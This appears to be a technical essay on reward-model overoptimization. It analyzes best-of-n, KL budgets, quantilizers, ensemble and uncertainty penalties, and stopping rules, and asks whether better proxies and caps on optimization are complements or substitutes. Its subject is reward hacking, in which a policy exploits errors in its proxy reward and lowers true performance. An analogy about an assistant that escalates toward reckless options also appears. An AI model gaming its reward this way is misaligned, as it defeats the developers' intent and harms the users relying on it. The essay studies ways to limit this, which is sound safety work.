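Unlike in the proof's dataset, each response in the experiment's dataset appears in only one comparison, so the data contain no ranking of more than two responses. In the selection problem this would make the data nearly useless. All winners would look equally good, and a policy that picked one would gain 0.56σ on average, however large M was. The test responses were also new, and in the selection problem a comparison gives no information about responses outside it.

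The measured reward kept rising with M anyway. The proxies must have learned features of good responses that carry over to new responses, as one would expect of neural networks. The theory represents this generalization only through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. So their experiment is better evidence for the formula than for the mechanism they derive it from.

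The assumption of normally distributed rewards seems to be a smaller problem. Aouad and colleagues checked four test prompts, and the gold scores for each had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Very good responses were therefore probably rarer than under a normal distribution. If so, the ceiling from the KL budget should still hold for those prompts, though four prompts are too few to show that it holds for others.

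### The location of the peak and the decline after it

The advice to set K near log(pM) is about where the peak occurs, but the main fits describe its height. An appendix plots full best-of-n curves for the smallest proxy at four dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but doesn't fit a law to where they peak. All the best-of-n tests stop at n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. If a curve is still rising there, its recorded peak is only the last point tested.

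The height of the peak is only weak evidence of its location. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, the height is a/2 times the location in d. If a stayed the same as the dataset grew, a height that rises with √(log M) would mean that d at the peak does too, and the KL divergence at the peak would grow as log M, as the advice assumes. But Gao and colleagues found no clean trend in a as they added data.

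The theorem also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. The proxy in its proof is a posterior mean, the expected gold reward of each response given the comparisons. For such a proxy, the average gold reward of any policy equals its average proxy score. Stronger optimization can therefore stop raising the gold reward but can't lower it, and the theoretical curve rises and then stays flat. The warning against budgets above log(pM) depends instead on how real reward models behave.

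Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze a setting in which too many samples do cause harm. They measure proxy quality by root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows as the error times √n, because a larger sample is also more likely to include rare responses that the proxy may badly overrate. The bound is lowest when n is proportional to the error raised to the power −2/3, so halving the error allows about 1.6 times as many samples. They also construct cases in which the harm occurs, which shows that it isn't just an artifact of a loose bound.

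Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward means little when people supply only comparisons. They judge policies by their win rate and proxies by how often they misrank a pair of ordinary responses. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method, but the loss from overoptimization still grows roughly as n times the pairwise error. In one standard case, where the chi-squared divergence measures how far a good policy is from the reference policy, halving the error allows n to be about 1.4 times as large.

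Comparing these results with the law for M requires an assumption about how quickly the error falls as data accumulate. In many simple statistical problems, it falls as 1/√M. At that rate, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the best n about eightfold by Huang and colleagues' formula and about fivefold by Sriraman and Block's. The KL budget would rise by about 2.1 or 1.6 nats, respectively, compared with 3.1 to 6.2 nats in Aouad and colleagues' model. The budget grows with the logarithm of M in all three approaches, but more slowly in the two that allow for harm. A developer who raised n 500-fold along with the data, as K = log(pM) implies, could go far past the best n if the reward model makes rare but large errors.

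## Are limiting optimization and improving the objective complements or substitutes?

More preference data raises the amount of optimization a developer can usefully apply, but only slowly. This seems to support two opposite conclusions. If a better proxy makes more optimization safe, developers need caps less as their proxies improve. But if a better proxy helps only when someone optimizes harder against it, developers have a greater need for good ways to set caps. The result of economists' test for telling complements from substitutes depends on whether one applies it to optimization strength or to the cap that restricts it.

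### The economists' test

Two inputs are complements if increasing one raises the marginal return to the other (the benefit of adding a little more of it), and substitutes if increasing one lowers that return. When output is a smooth function of both inputs, the cross-derivative measures this effect, so it is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

A driver who goes faster saves time but is more likely to crash, and potholes add to the danger. An extra 20 km/h is worth more on a smooth road than on a bad one, so speed and road quality are complements. Economists also say the driver's payoff has increasing differences, because the difference in payoff between driving at 80 km/h and at 60 km/h grows as the road improves.

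A better starting model and stronger optimization were substitutes in the experiment of Gao and colleagues, whose larger policy gained less from optimization.

If two inputs have increasing differences, the best level of one does not fall when the other rises (Topkis's theorem). If 80 is the best speed on a bad road, for example, the driver does at least as well at 80 as at 60. Repairing the road raises the benefit of going from 60 to 80, so 80 is still at least as good as 60. The same is true of any other slower speed, so repairs never give the driver a reason to slow down. The argument doesn't require a smooth curve or a single best speed, so it also applies to best-of-n, where n must be a whole number.

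### Proxy quality and optimization strength

To apply the test, we need a single scale for proxy quality, but reward models can improve in several ways. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on new comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. They found only weak evidence for this. But in their fitted curves, larger reward models have a lower b, so we can use b as an inverse measure of quality.

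For best-of-n, the gold reward is d(a − b·d), where d is optimization strength, so the marginal return to strength is a − 2bd. Lowering b raises this return by 2d times the reduction. If a better proxy lowers b without lowering a, quality and strength are therefore complements at any d above zero. If a also falls, they are still complements once d exceeds the drop in a divided by twice the drop in b.

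For reinforcement learning, the gold reward is d(a − b·log d), with slope a − b(1 + log d). Lowering b raises this slope only if 1 + log d is positive, so d must be above 1/e, or about 0.37. Below that value, quality and strength are substitutes under the formula, but this range covers only the first 0.14 nats, where the formula is unreliable. A run that reaches 10 nats has a d of about 3.2, well above the threshold, so quality and strength are complements there.

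In the bound that Aouad and colleagues prove, only the scarcer of the KL budget and the data limits the gain. Economists call such inputs perfect complements, the extreme case of complementarity. The textbook example is left and right shoes, since a spare shoe of either kind is useless.

Suppose again that 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt. With 600 comparisons, increasing the budget from 2 to 5 nats raises the upper bound on the gain from 2.0 to 2.3 standard deviations of gold reward. With 300,000 comparisons, the same increase raises it from 2.0 to 3.2. At 2 nats, the additional 299,400 comparisons do not raise the bound. For large datasets, the gain of the policy that Aouad and colleagues construct has the same form as this bound.

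### What the cap changes

Proxy quality and optimization strength are complements, but this doesn't make proxy quality and a cap on optimization complements, because a cap restricts strength. Similarly, a smoother road makes a speed limit less valuable because it makes speed more valuable.

This example uses invented values for two proxies that obey the best-of-n formula. Proxy A has a = 1 and b = 0.25, so its gold reward peaks at d = 2. Proxy B is better, with a = 1.1 and b = 0.15, so its gold reward peaks at d = 3.67.

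| Optimization applied | Gold reward with A | Gold reward with B | Value of the better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap at d = 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Cap at each proxy's own peak | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| No cap, d = 5 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| No cap, d = 10 | −15.00 | −4.00 | 11.00 |

Suppose the available optimization reaches d = 5. With A, an ideal cap, placed exactly at the peak, raises the gold reward by 2.25, from −1.25 to 1.00. With B, it adds only 0.27, so the better proxy removes most of the need for a cap. Likewise, switching from A to B raises the gold reward by 3.00 without the cap but only 1.02 with it, because the cap already prevents much of the damage that B would have prevented.

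This result does not depend on the particular numbers. The value of an ideal cap is the gain from using less strength than is available. If better proxy quality raises the return to every increase in strength, it lowers the return to every decrease, including the decrease a cap imposes. So if the available strength stays the same, quality and an ideal cap are substitutes wherever quality and strength are complements.

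If the available strength grows, a cap is needed again, even with B. At about d = 7.5, an ideal cap is worth as much with B as it was with A at d = 5. At d = 10, its value with B rises further to 6.02, and using B without a cap leaves the outputs worse than they were before any optimization.

The fixed cap at d = 1 has the opposite problem. It is safe with both proxies, but a developer who never loosens it gains only 0.20 from the better proxy, compared with 1.02 when the cap moves to each proxy's peak, and so forgoes about 80% of the possible improvement. A less strict cap forgoes less. If the developer leaves the cap at A's peak, B yields 1.60, a gain of 0.60.

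These distances are too large for best-of-n in practice, since d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples. But halving every distance, doubling a and quadrupling b would leave all the rewards unchanged. A would then peak at about 6 samples and B at about 77, and the uncapped case would need about 1,400 instead of 200 billion. The case at d = 10 would still be impractical with best-of-n, so it is best read as representing a stronger method with a similar curve.

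A cap on optimization can raise the gold reward only because real gold-reward curves eventually fall. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the curve only levels off, so a cap would save computation but would not improve the reward, however few comparisons the developer had.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds the same dependence on proxy error for soft best-of-n, a gentler restriction that picks among the n samples at random but favors those with higher scores. The paper's bound has one term for the reward that optimization can gain and another for the error from using a proxy. Ordinary best-of-n is preferable if the proxy has no error, but soft best-of-n can perform better when there is error, because it gives up some of the possible gain to reduce the damage. This comparison rests on bounds, so it does not show how quickly the benefit of softening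 shrinks as a reward model improves.

### The cost of a misplaced cap

Nobody can place a cap exactly at the peak. For best-of-n, we can calculate the cost of missing by rewriting the formula around the peak d*:

R = a²/(4b) − b(d − d*)².

The first term is the height of the peak, so missing the peak by a distance e in either direction loses b·e². Leaving out the cap also misses the peak, but by more. At d = 5, optimization against A without a cap overshoots the peak by 3 and loses 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is the value of the ideal cap.

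A badly placed cap does less harm with a better proxy because b is lower. Missing the peak by 1 causes a loss of 0.25 with A and 0.15 with B. Under the reinforcement learning formula, missing the peak d* by a small amount e causes a loss of about b·e²/(2d*), so a better proxy helps both by lowering b and by moving the peak further out. With a = 1, overshooting the peak by 2 causes a loss of 0.16 when b is 0.4 and 0.05 when b is 0.3.

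This advantage depends on developers missing the peak by a similar distance with both proxies. They may instead miss by a similar proportion, since a later peak lies further from the range they have tested. Under best-of-n, a cap that is 50% too high or too low always loses a quarter of the peak's height, which is 0.25 with A and 0.50 with B. The same proportional error therefore causes a larger absolute loss with the better proxy.

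A developer may also misjudge the proxy. Someone who has A but mistakes it for B will set the cap at 3.67 and get a gold reward of 0.31 instead of 1.00, a loss of 0.69. The opposite mistake loses only 0.42. Both caps are equally far from the correct one, but overrating the proxy loses more reward because A has the higher b. A developer who thinks A and B are equally likely should therefore set the cap at d = 2.6, a little below the midpoint between the two peaks (2.8).

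This is a fairly weak reason for caution because it concerns only the average reward. Rare but very bad outputs would justify a tighter cap than these formulas give.

### Dividing research effort

Suppose a developer can fund a better proxy, research that finds where the peak is, or both. The research lets the developer set the ideal cap on optimization for whichever proxy is in use. The value of each project depends on what the developer would otherwise do.

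| Starting point, using proxy A | Better proxy alone adds | Ideal cap alone adds | Both together add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap at d = 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| No cap, d = 5 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.27 |
| No cap, d = 10 | 11.00 | 16.00 | 17.02 |

The two projects are complements for a developer who starts with the strict cap. Together they add almost three times the sum of what they add separately, because the better proxy makes more optimization safe and the research on caps lets the developer use it. They are substitutes for a developer who starts with no cap, because each prevents much of the damage that the other would.

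If the uncapped developer can afford only one project and both cost the same, the better proxy is the right choice at d = 5 and the cap at d = 10. The choice switches at about d = 6.3, above which the better proxy without a cap does worse than the poorer proxy with one.

Jeremy Gillen argues for combining the two in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). He proposes an agent that has a measure of how reliable its representation of the goal is and limits its optimization accordingly, so the limit loosens as the information about the goal improves. Gillen expects this approach to "stack on top of" value learning, the effort to have AI systems learn what people want. Stacking is weaker than complementarity, since the benefits of two unrelated projects also add up. But his proposal fits the case of the strict cap, where a better proxy yields little unless someone has a justified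 way to loosen the limit.

Other writers treat the two strategies as alternative remedies for one problem. In *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) imagines an executive, Alice, who asks her assistant, Bob, to get her to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. Bob first considers sensible options like a taxi or a train, then a helicopter, a driver willing to break the speed limit, and finally a private jet from which Alice would parachute onto the hotel roof.

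Bob could have avoided this by thinking harder about the purpose of the trip, perhaps asking Alice about costs, legal risk and physical risk. He could also have stopped at the first fairly good option. Either would have ruled out the parachute, so each makes the other less necessary.

Cotton-Barratt generally prefers thinking more about the purpose, because this has little downside beyond the time it takes. He thinks some combination of the remedies will often be best, since people usually act on an imperfect understanding of what they want. When the purpose is very clear, as in the final of a chess tournament, he recommends heavy optimization. This fits with treating the remedies as substitutes, because limiting optimization is less useful when the purpose is clearer.

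In a rough calculation, he supposes that each doubling of the time spent thinking about the purpose makes the rest of the work 10% better. It is then best to spend about 12% of the time on the purpose. The calculation multiplies the time left for the work by how well that time is used, so neither has any value without the other. With complements like these, the best plan usually puts something into both, though not necessarily in equal parts.

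A reader's comment on *Don't Over-Optimize Things* treats proxy quality and optimization effort as complements, saying that putting a lot of effort into optimizing a proxy is most worthwhile when the proxy is already fairly good. The reader also questions another of Cotton-Barratt's reasons for optimizing hard, that some options may be hundreds of times better than others. If a proxy shows such large differences, the result is very sensitive to the factors the proxy includes, and it may be just as sensitive to factors the proxy leaves out.

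*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) presents a choice between two research programs. One would make reward models and other helper systems harder to exploit. The other would develop "fault tolerant" alignment methods, which work even when the helper systems have weaknesses. FAR AI favors fault tolerance because few people work on it and it seems plausibly tractable, whereas years of robustness research have brought only modest progress.

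Fault tolerance includes reducing the pressure on the helper, though it covers more than caps. FAR AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning, in which the system only learns to match human demonstrations. But imitation also limits the system to about human performance. A tight cap has a similar drawback, since a system under little pressure to exploit its helper also gains less.

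FAR AI's ratings are subjective, and its argument is about how much progress an additional researcher could make in each field. The economists' test cannot settle that, because two projects may be strong complements and still deserve very unequal funding if one is already crowded. The two strategies also have different drawbacks. *GRPO-Guard*, a 2025 paper on training image generators, notes that larger reward models and ensembles require much more computation, whereas early stopping can end training before the model has improved as much as it could.

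Most developers already limit optimization to some extent. Aouad and colleagues describe a KL budget as the consensus recipe, so the practical question is usually where to set the limit. If existing limits are too strict, better proxies and better methods for setting limits are complements, and neglecting either one wastes much of the work on the other. If existing limits are too loose, progress on either one reduces the need for the other, at least until stronger optimization becomes available.

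Developers also have a reason to let limits become too loose. A commenter on Gillen's proposal warns that it will always be tempting to let an agent optimize a little more, because each step does little additional damage. The best-of-n formula supports this near the peak. With B, overshooting the peak by 0.5 lowers the reward by only 0.04, which would be hard to notice in noisy measurements, but ten steps of that size lower it by 3.75, almost twice the reward at the peak. Gillen hopes that a limit derived from theory will be less tempting to change than a number someone chose by hand, though he concedes that developers will still be tempted to bypass it.

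## How can a limit be set from what is known about the proxy's errors?

A limit derived from theory has to start from something measurable about the proxy's errors. The simplest measure is their average size on ordinary outputs, and the quantilizer is one way to turn that average into a limit.

### The quantilizer guarantee

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, as ranked by the proxy. For a language model, the base distribution can be the outputs of the reference policy. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is or which outputs cause it.

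No rule gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer under this guarantee. If a rule makes one output more than 1/q times as likely, and that output is the only harmful one, the expected harm also grows by a factor of more than 1/q. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible harm must therefore stay within the factor of 1/q for every output. Among such rules, the one with the highest average score applies the full factor to the highest-scoring outputs, as a quantilizer does.

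Best-of-n offers the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q, because it returns one of n ordinary draws. For the same guarantee, best-of-10 returns an output at the proxy's 91st percentile on average, slightly below the 95th for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

A quantilizer is easy to approximate with a language model, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The system can draw 100 outputs and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random. Each draw then has at most a 10% chance of being returned, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary output.

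MIRI points out that the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution. If ordinary actions already carry a serious risk, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely. This matters for harms that arise only from a combination of actions. If each action does separate damage, the total still grows by no more than a factor of ten.

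### From an average error to a cap

Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overrates the outputs of the base distribution, counting underrated outputs as zero. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, so the average overrating among its outputs is at most k/q. The average true value of its outputs is therefore at least their average proxy score minus k/q.

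If proxy scores are uniform on 0 to 1 under the base distribution, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and

guaranteed value = 1 − q/2 − k/q.

A smaller q raises the average score but also the possible error. The slope with respect to q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero at

q = √(2k), where the guaranteed value is 1 − √(2k).

| Average overestimate k | Best q | KL divergence (nats) | Guaranteed value at the best q | Guaranteed value at q = 0.01 |
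|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | −1.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.00125 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Without any selection, the guaranteed value is 0.5 − k. The formula gives the same value at q = 2k, so selecting more strictly than that has a worse guarantee than not optimizing. For k = 0.005, the threshold is q = 0.01.

Each time k falls to a quarter of its value, the best q halves, which adds 0.69 nats. If the error falls as 1/√M, 500 times as many comparisons would let 1/q grow about fivefold, as n does in Sriraman and Block's formula.

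These values describe the worst case, in which every overrated output lies in the top fraction q. If the proxy overrated all outputs equally, the loss would be k at any q, so the developer wouldn't need a cap.

A developer who knows only the net error gets a weaker guarantee, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the proxy can underrate an output by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.005, q = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the guaranteed value drops from 0.9 to 0. If c has no limit, only a policy that exactly imitates the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

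Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. A reinforcement learning agent optimizing this proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks.

Plain imitation of the demonstrations was harder to beat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain these results. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% contained only about four, and the networks trained on such selections were only approximate quantilizers.

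### A limit that loosens as the proxy improves

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold. Gillen's 2023 proposal sets q from a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data of the same kind. The simplest way to get such a bound is to hold back some labeled examples, measure the error on them and add a margin for chance. A better proxy has a smaller error bound, so it gets a smaller q.

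Gillen's agent gives each policy a probability distribution over its possible values rather than a single score. The bound limits how wrong these distributions can be, on average, over ordinary policies. Selection can increase that average error by a factor of at most 1/q. The agent considers every set of true values this limit allows and chooses the policies with the best worst case.

If the bound is on the average distance between the proxy and the true value, the solution is always a quantilizer. Gillen's own version sometimes gives a different solution, which also excludes the highest-scoring policies when their value is too uncertain.

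Generalization bounds can be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%. In the uniform example, a bound nine times too high would make q three times too large. With a true k of 0.005, the developer would set q at 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the value that the true k guarantees would fall modestly, from 0.90 to 0.83.

A commenter observed that some Goodharting would remain under this approach. Gillen replied that the amount should stay constant as the proxy improves and optimization increases with it. In the uniform example, however, the worst-case loss, k/q, falls from 0.10 to 0.05 when k is reduced from 0.02 to 0.005.

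For other distributions, the best q is the one at which the cutoff equals the guaranteed value. If the quantilizer lowers its cutoff slightly, the outputs it adds all score at the cutoff, so they raise the guaranteed value only if the cutoff is higher than that value. Since the guaranteed value is the selected outputs' average score minus k/q, the loss k/q at the best q must equal that average minus the cutoff.

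| Distribution of proxy scores | k | Best q | Worst-case loss k/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.047 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.0034 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Gillen's comment is exactly right for exponentially distributed scores and roughly right for normally distributed ones, where a fourteenfold reduction in error lowers the loss by a little over a quarter. If the upper tail were fat enough, the loss would grow as the proxy improved, because the selected scores would lie further above the cutoff.

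### Stopping at an angle

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from a different measure of proxy quality. They study small decision problems with a finite number of states and actions, such as moving around a grid. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Every policy is then a point inside a shape with flat walls, and every reward function is a direction in the same space. If the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order, the angle between their directions is zero.

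Optimization first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°. When the path reaches a boundary, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The proxy still rises after the turn, but by less per unit of distance.

The developer can use this slowdown to decide when to stop. Suppose the path now runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, and the developer knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. The angle between the path and the true reward's direction could then be as large as φ + θ. The true reward may start to fall once this sum exceeds 90°, or equivalently, once cos φ falls below sin θ. Since the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate, the developer should stop when the rate drops below sin θ times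 the maximum. A better proxy therefore permits more optimization, since the developer should stop at half the maximum rate when θ = 30° but can continue until the rate drops to about 17% of the maximum when θ = 10°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated problems. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With it, the true reward never fell, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. About four-fifths of the cases had no fall to prevent. The rule also stops as soon as a single reward function within the angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The losses tended to be smaller when θ was small.

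Setting θ too large only makes the rule stop optimization too early, while setting it too small is, in the worst case, as bad as having no rule. A cautious developer would therefore overstate θ and accept a larger loss from stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their methods mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

The rule would be difficult to apply to a language model because it requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each state. Developers could only estimate these frequencies from samples, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that such estimates may be resource-intensive and noisy.

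### Calibrating against the true reward

A developer who can score some outputs by the true reward doesn't need a bound on the proxy's error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that starts from outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n selects rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so the ranks and true scores are enough to predict the average true reward at every n. HedgeTune then finds the n at which the curve of predicted true reward is flat.

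This calibration happens only once, so the true scores can come from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every output. But the set must include enough of the high-scoring outputs that are likely to be selected. At n = 1,000, 63% of selected outputs come from the proxy's top 0.1%, and a set of 10,000 scored outputs contains only about ten from that top 0.1%.

The method relies on a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs below the proxy's 30th percentile and for those between the 80th and 99th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward then falls from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.43 at n = 2, rises to 0.82 at n = 15 and falls again to 0.37 at n = 100, so it has two turning points.

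In this example, a developer who tested only n = 1 and n = 2 would wrongly conclude that any optimization does harm. For best-of-n, the theorem's claim does hold if the true reward rises and then falls only once along the proxy's ranking. To be safe, a developer can use the same data to compute the predicted curve for the whole range of n instead of accepting the first flat point.

Khalaf and colleagues measured the gain from tuning the randomness in soft best-of-n, using a proxy with an artificial flaw. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. With the flaw confined to the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n gave around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples upward.

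They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger gold model. When the gold reward rose and then fell as optimization increased, tuning could stop at the peak. With some proxies, optimization lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best setting was no optimization.

Khalaf and colleagues propose another method, best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the ideal KL-penalized solution with the same average proxy score. A developer could therefore use sampling to look for a good penalty weight before running any reinforcement learning, at least if training comes close to the ideal solution.

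### Building caution into the objective

All these rules leave the proxy's ranking unchanged and limit how far up that ranking the system goes. Another approach lowers the scores of outputs that the proxy may be overrating.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. It compares three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With a quarter of the training labels wrong, best-of-n overoptimized the average. It did not overoptimize the lowest score or the penalized average at up to 12,500 samples. At 12,500 samples, all three methods beat a single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones.

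In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's cautious scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the remaining decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made performance significantly worse. The ensemble therefore removed most of the need for a KL penalty, but not all of it. It still helped when the reward models were larger or had more data.

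An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Members that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data may all overrate the same output, in which case neither using the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement would help.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and estimate its uncertainty separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The prediction tends to be worse for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. They tested this on reasoning problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct, so they didn't need another model as the gold standard.

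| Percentage of correct answers | Reward model at its best N | Reward model at N = 512 | Reward model with caution at N = 512 | Caution alone at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The first column of results gives the accuracy that an ideal cap would achieve with the ordinary reward model. On GSM8K, the cautious score achieves higher accuracy than this without any cap. On the other two tests, it prevents some of the decline but falls short of the ideal cap. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K problems, so its estimates may have been worse on the other tests.

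Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model, worked best on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it worked nearly as well as combining the two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a preference for typical answers. The weight on caution also needs tuning, since accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

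Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they also exclude unusual responses that are better. Sriraman and Block concede that their variant of best-of-n, which removes overoptimization in theory, may be too conservative in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects to the distribution of reward scores among the sampled responses, selecting aggressively when very high scores are rare and conservatively when the upper tail is heavy.

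### Is caution a better proxy or a limit?

A limit can at best stop optimization at the peak of true performance, while a better proxy raises that peak. By this test, the cautious score is a better proxy on GSM8K, since true performance peaked at 82.6% with it and at 79.3% with the reward model alone.

Some cautious scores only limit optimization, as the KL penalty did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They deduct from the proxy score based only on how unusual an output is, which keeps the policy close to the reference. If the deduction also reflects how likely the proxy is to be wrong about that output, it adds information that the proxy lacked.

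The quantilizer fits this description because it maximizes the worst-case true value when the developer knows only the average overestimate, not which outputs the proxy overrates. Maximizing the worst case therefore leads to a cap when the developer doesn't know where the errors are. Error estimates for individual outputs let the developer be more selective about where to be cautious.

A posterior mean, the expected true value of an output given all the evidence, makes the fullest use of what is known about the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues prove that optimizing it can't lower the expected true value, so no cap on optimization is necessary.

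For example, suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each output's measured score is its true value plus independent noise. Output A scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and output B scores 4 with a noise variance of 4. Dividing each score by one plus its noise variance gives the posterior mean, which is 1.5 for A and 0.8 for B. A is therefore the better choice, even though B has the higher measured score.

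This works only if the system has the right prior and the right noise model. If it assumes that B's noise variance is also 1, B's posterior mean becomes 2.0 and the system selects B. With more outputs to choose from, the system is more likely to find one whose noise it has underestimated, so optimization exploits errors in the assumptions just as it exploits errors in an ordinary proxy. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that Bayesian learning offers little guarantee of good choices without realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Nobody can check that assumption for human preferences, so a developer who uses a posterior mean still has a reason to keep a cap.

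### Errors on ordinary and optimized outputs

Every rule based on average error is open to the objection that developers measure the error on ordinary outputs, while optimization produces unusual ones, where the proxy may be far less accurate.

The quantilizer guarantee partly answers this objection. A quantilizer's outputs are all possible under the base distribution, and the factor of 1/q allows for every error being among them. However, the guarantee holds only if k is correct, and rare errors can make a measured k much too low. Suppose the proxy overrates one output in 10,000 by 1,000 units. This adds 0.1 to k, but a test on 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. A developer who measures k as 0.005 and sets q at 0.1 expects a guaranteed value of 0.9, but the correct guaranteed value is −0.1. If errors are bounded, the developer can add a margin for what the test may have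 missed, but this is much harder when errors have heavy tails.

A limit is harder to set for reinforcement learning because it can produce outputs that almost never occur under the reference policy. Carey proves that if a policy ever takes an action outside the base distribution, the proxy's average error under that distribution does not bound the possible loss. Scoring some of the optimized outputs by the true reward avoids this problem, but only works if people can judge those outputs.

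### A performance peak is not a safety limit

Stopping at the peak also has a problem, even when the developer finds it exactly, because the average true reward can be high despite rare disasters.

Suppose a harm occurs in one of every 1,000,000 outputs of the reference policy, and the developer can tolerate it in one of every 10,000. A quantilizer can raise the harm's rate by a factor of at most 1/q, so keeping it within the tolerated 100-fold increase requires q to be at least 0.01. This limit depends only on the base rate and the tolerated rate. In the uniform example, a proxy with k = 0.005 has its best guaranteed average at q = 0.1, which is already above the limit. If k falls to 0.000005, the best q for the average is about 0.003, at which the harm could occur in up to 3.2 of every 10,000 outputs. The developer should stay at 0.01, which lowers the guaranteed average only from 0.997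 to 0.995.

A KL budget can't replace this limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of the harm from one in a million to about 38%. Best-of-n is safer than a KL budget here because, at n = 100, it can't raise that probability by more than a factor of 100.

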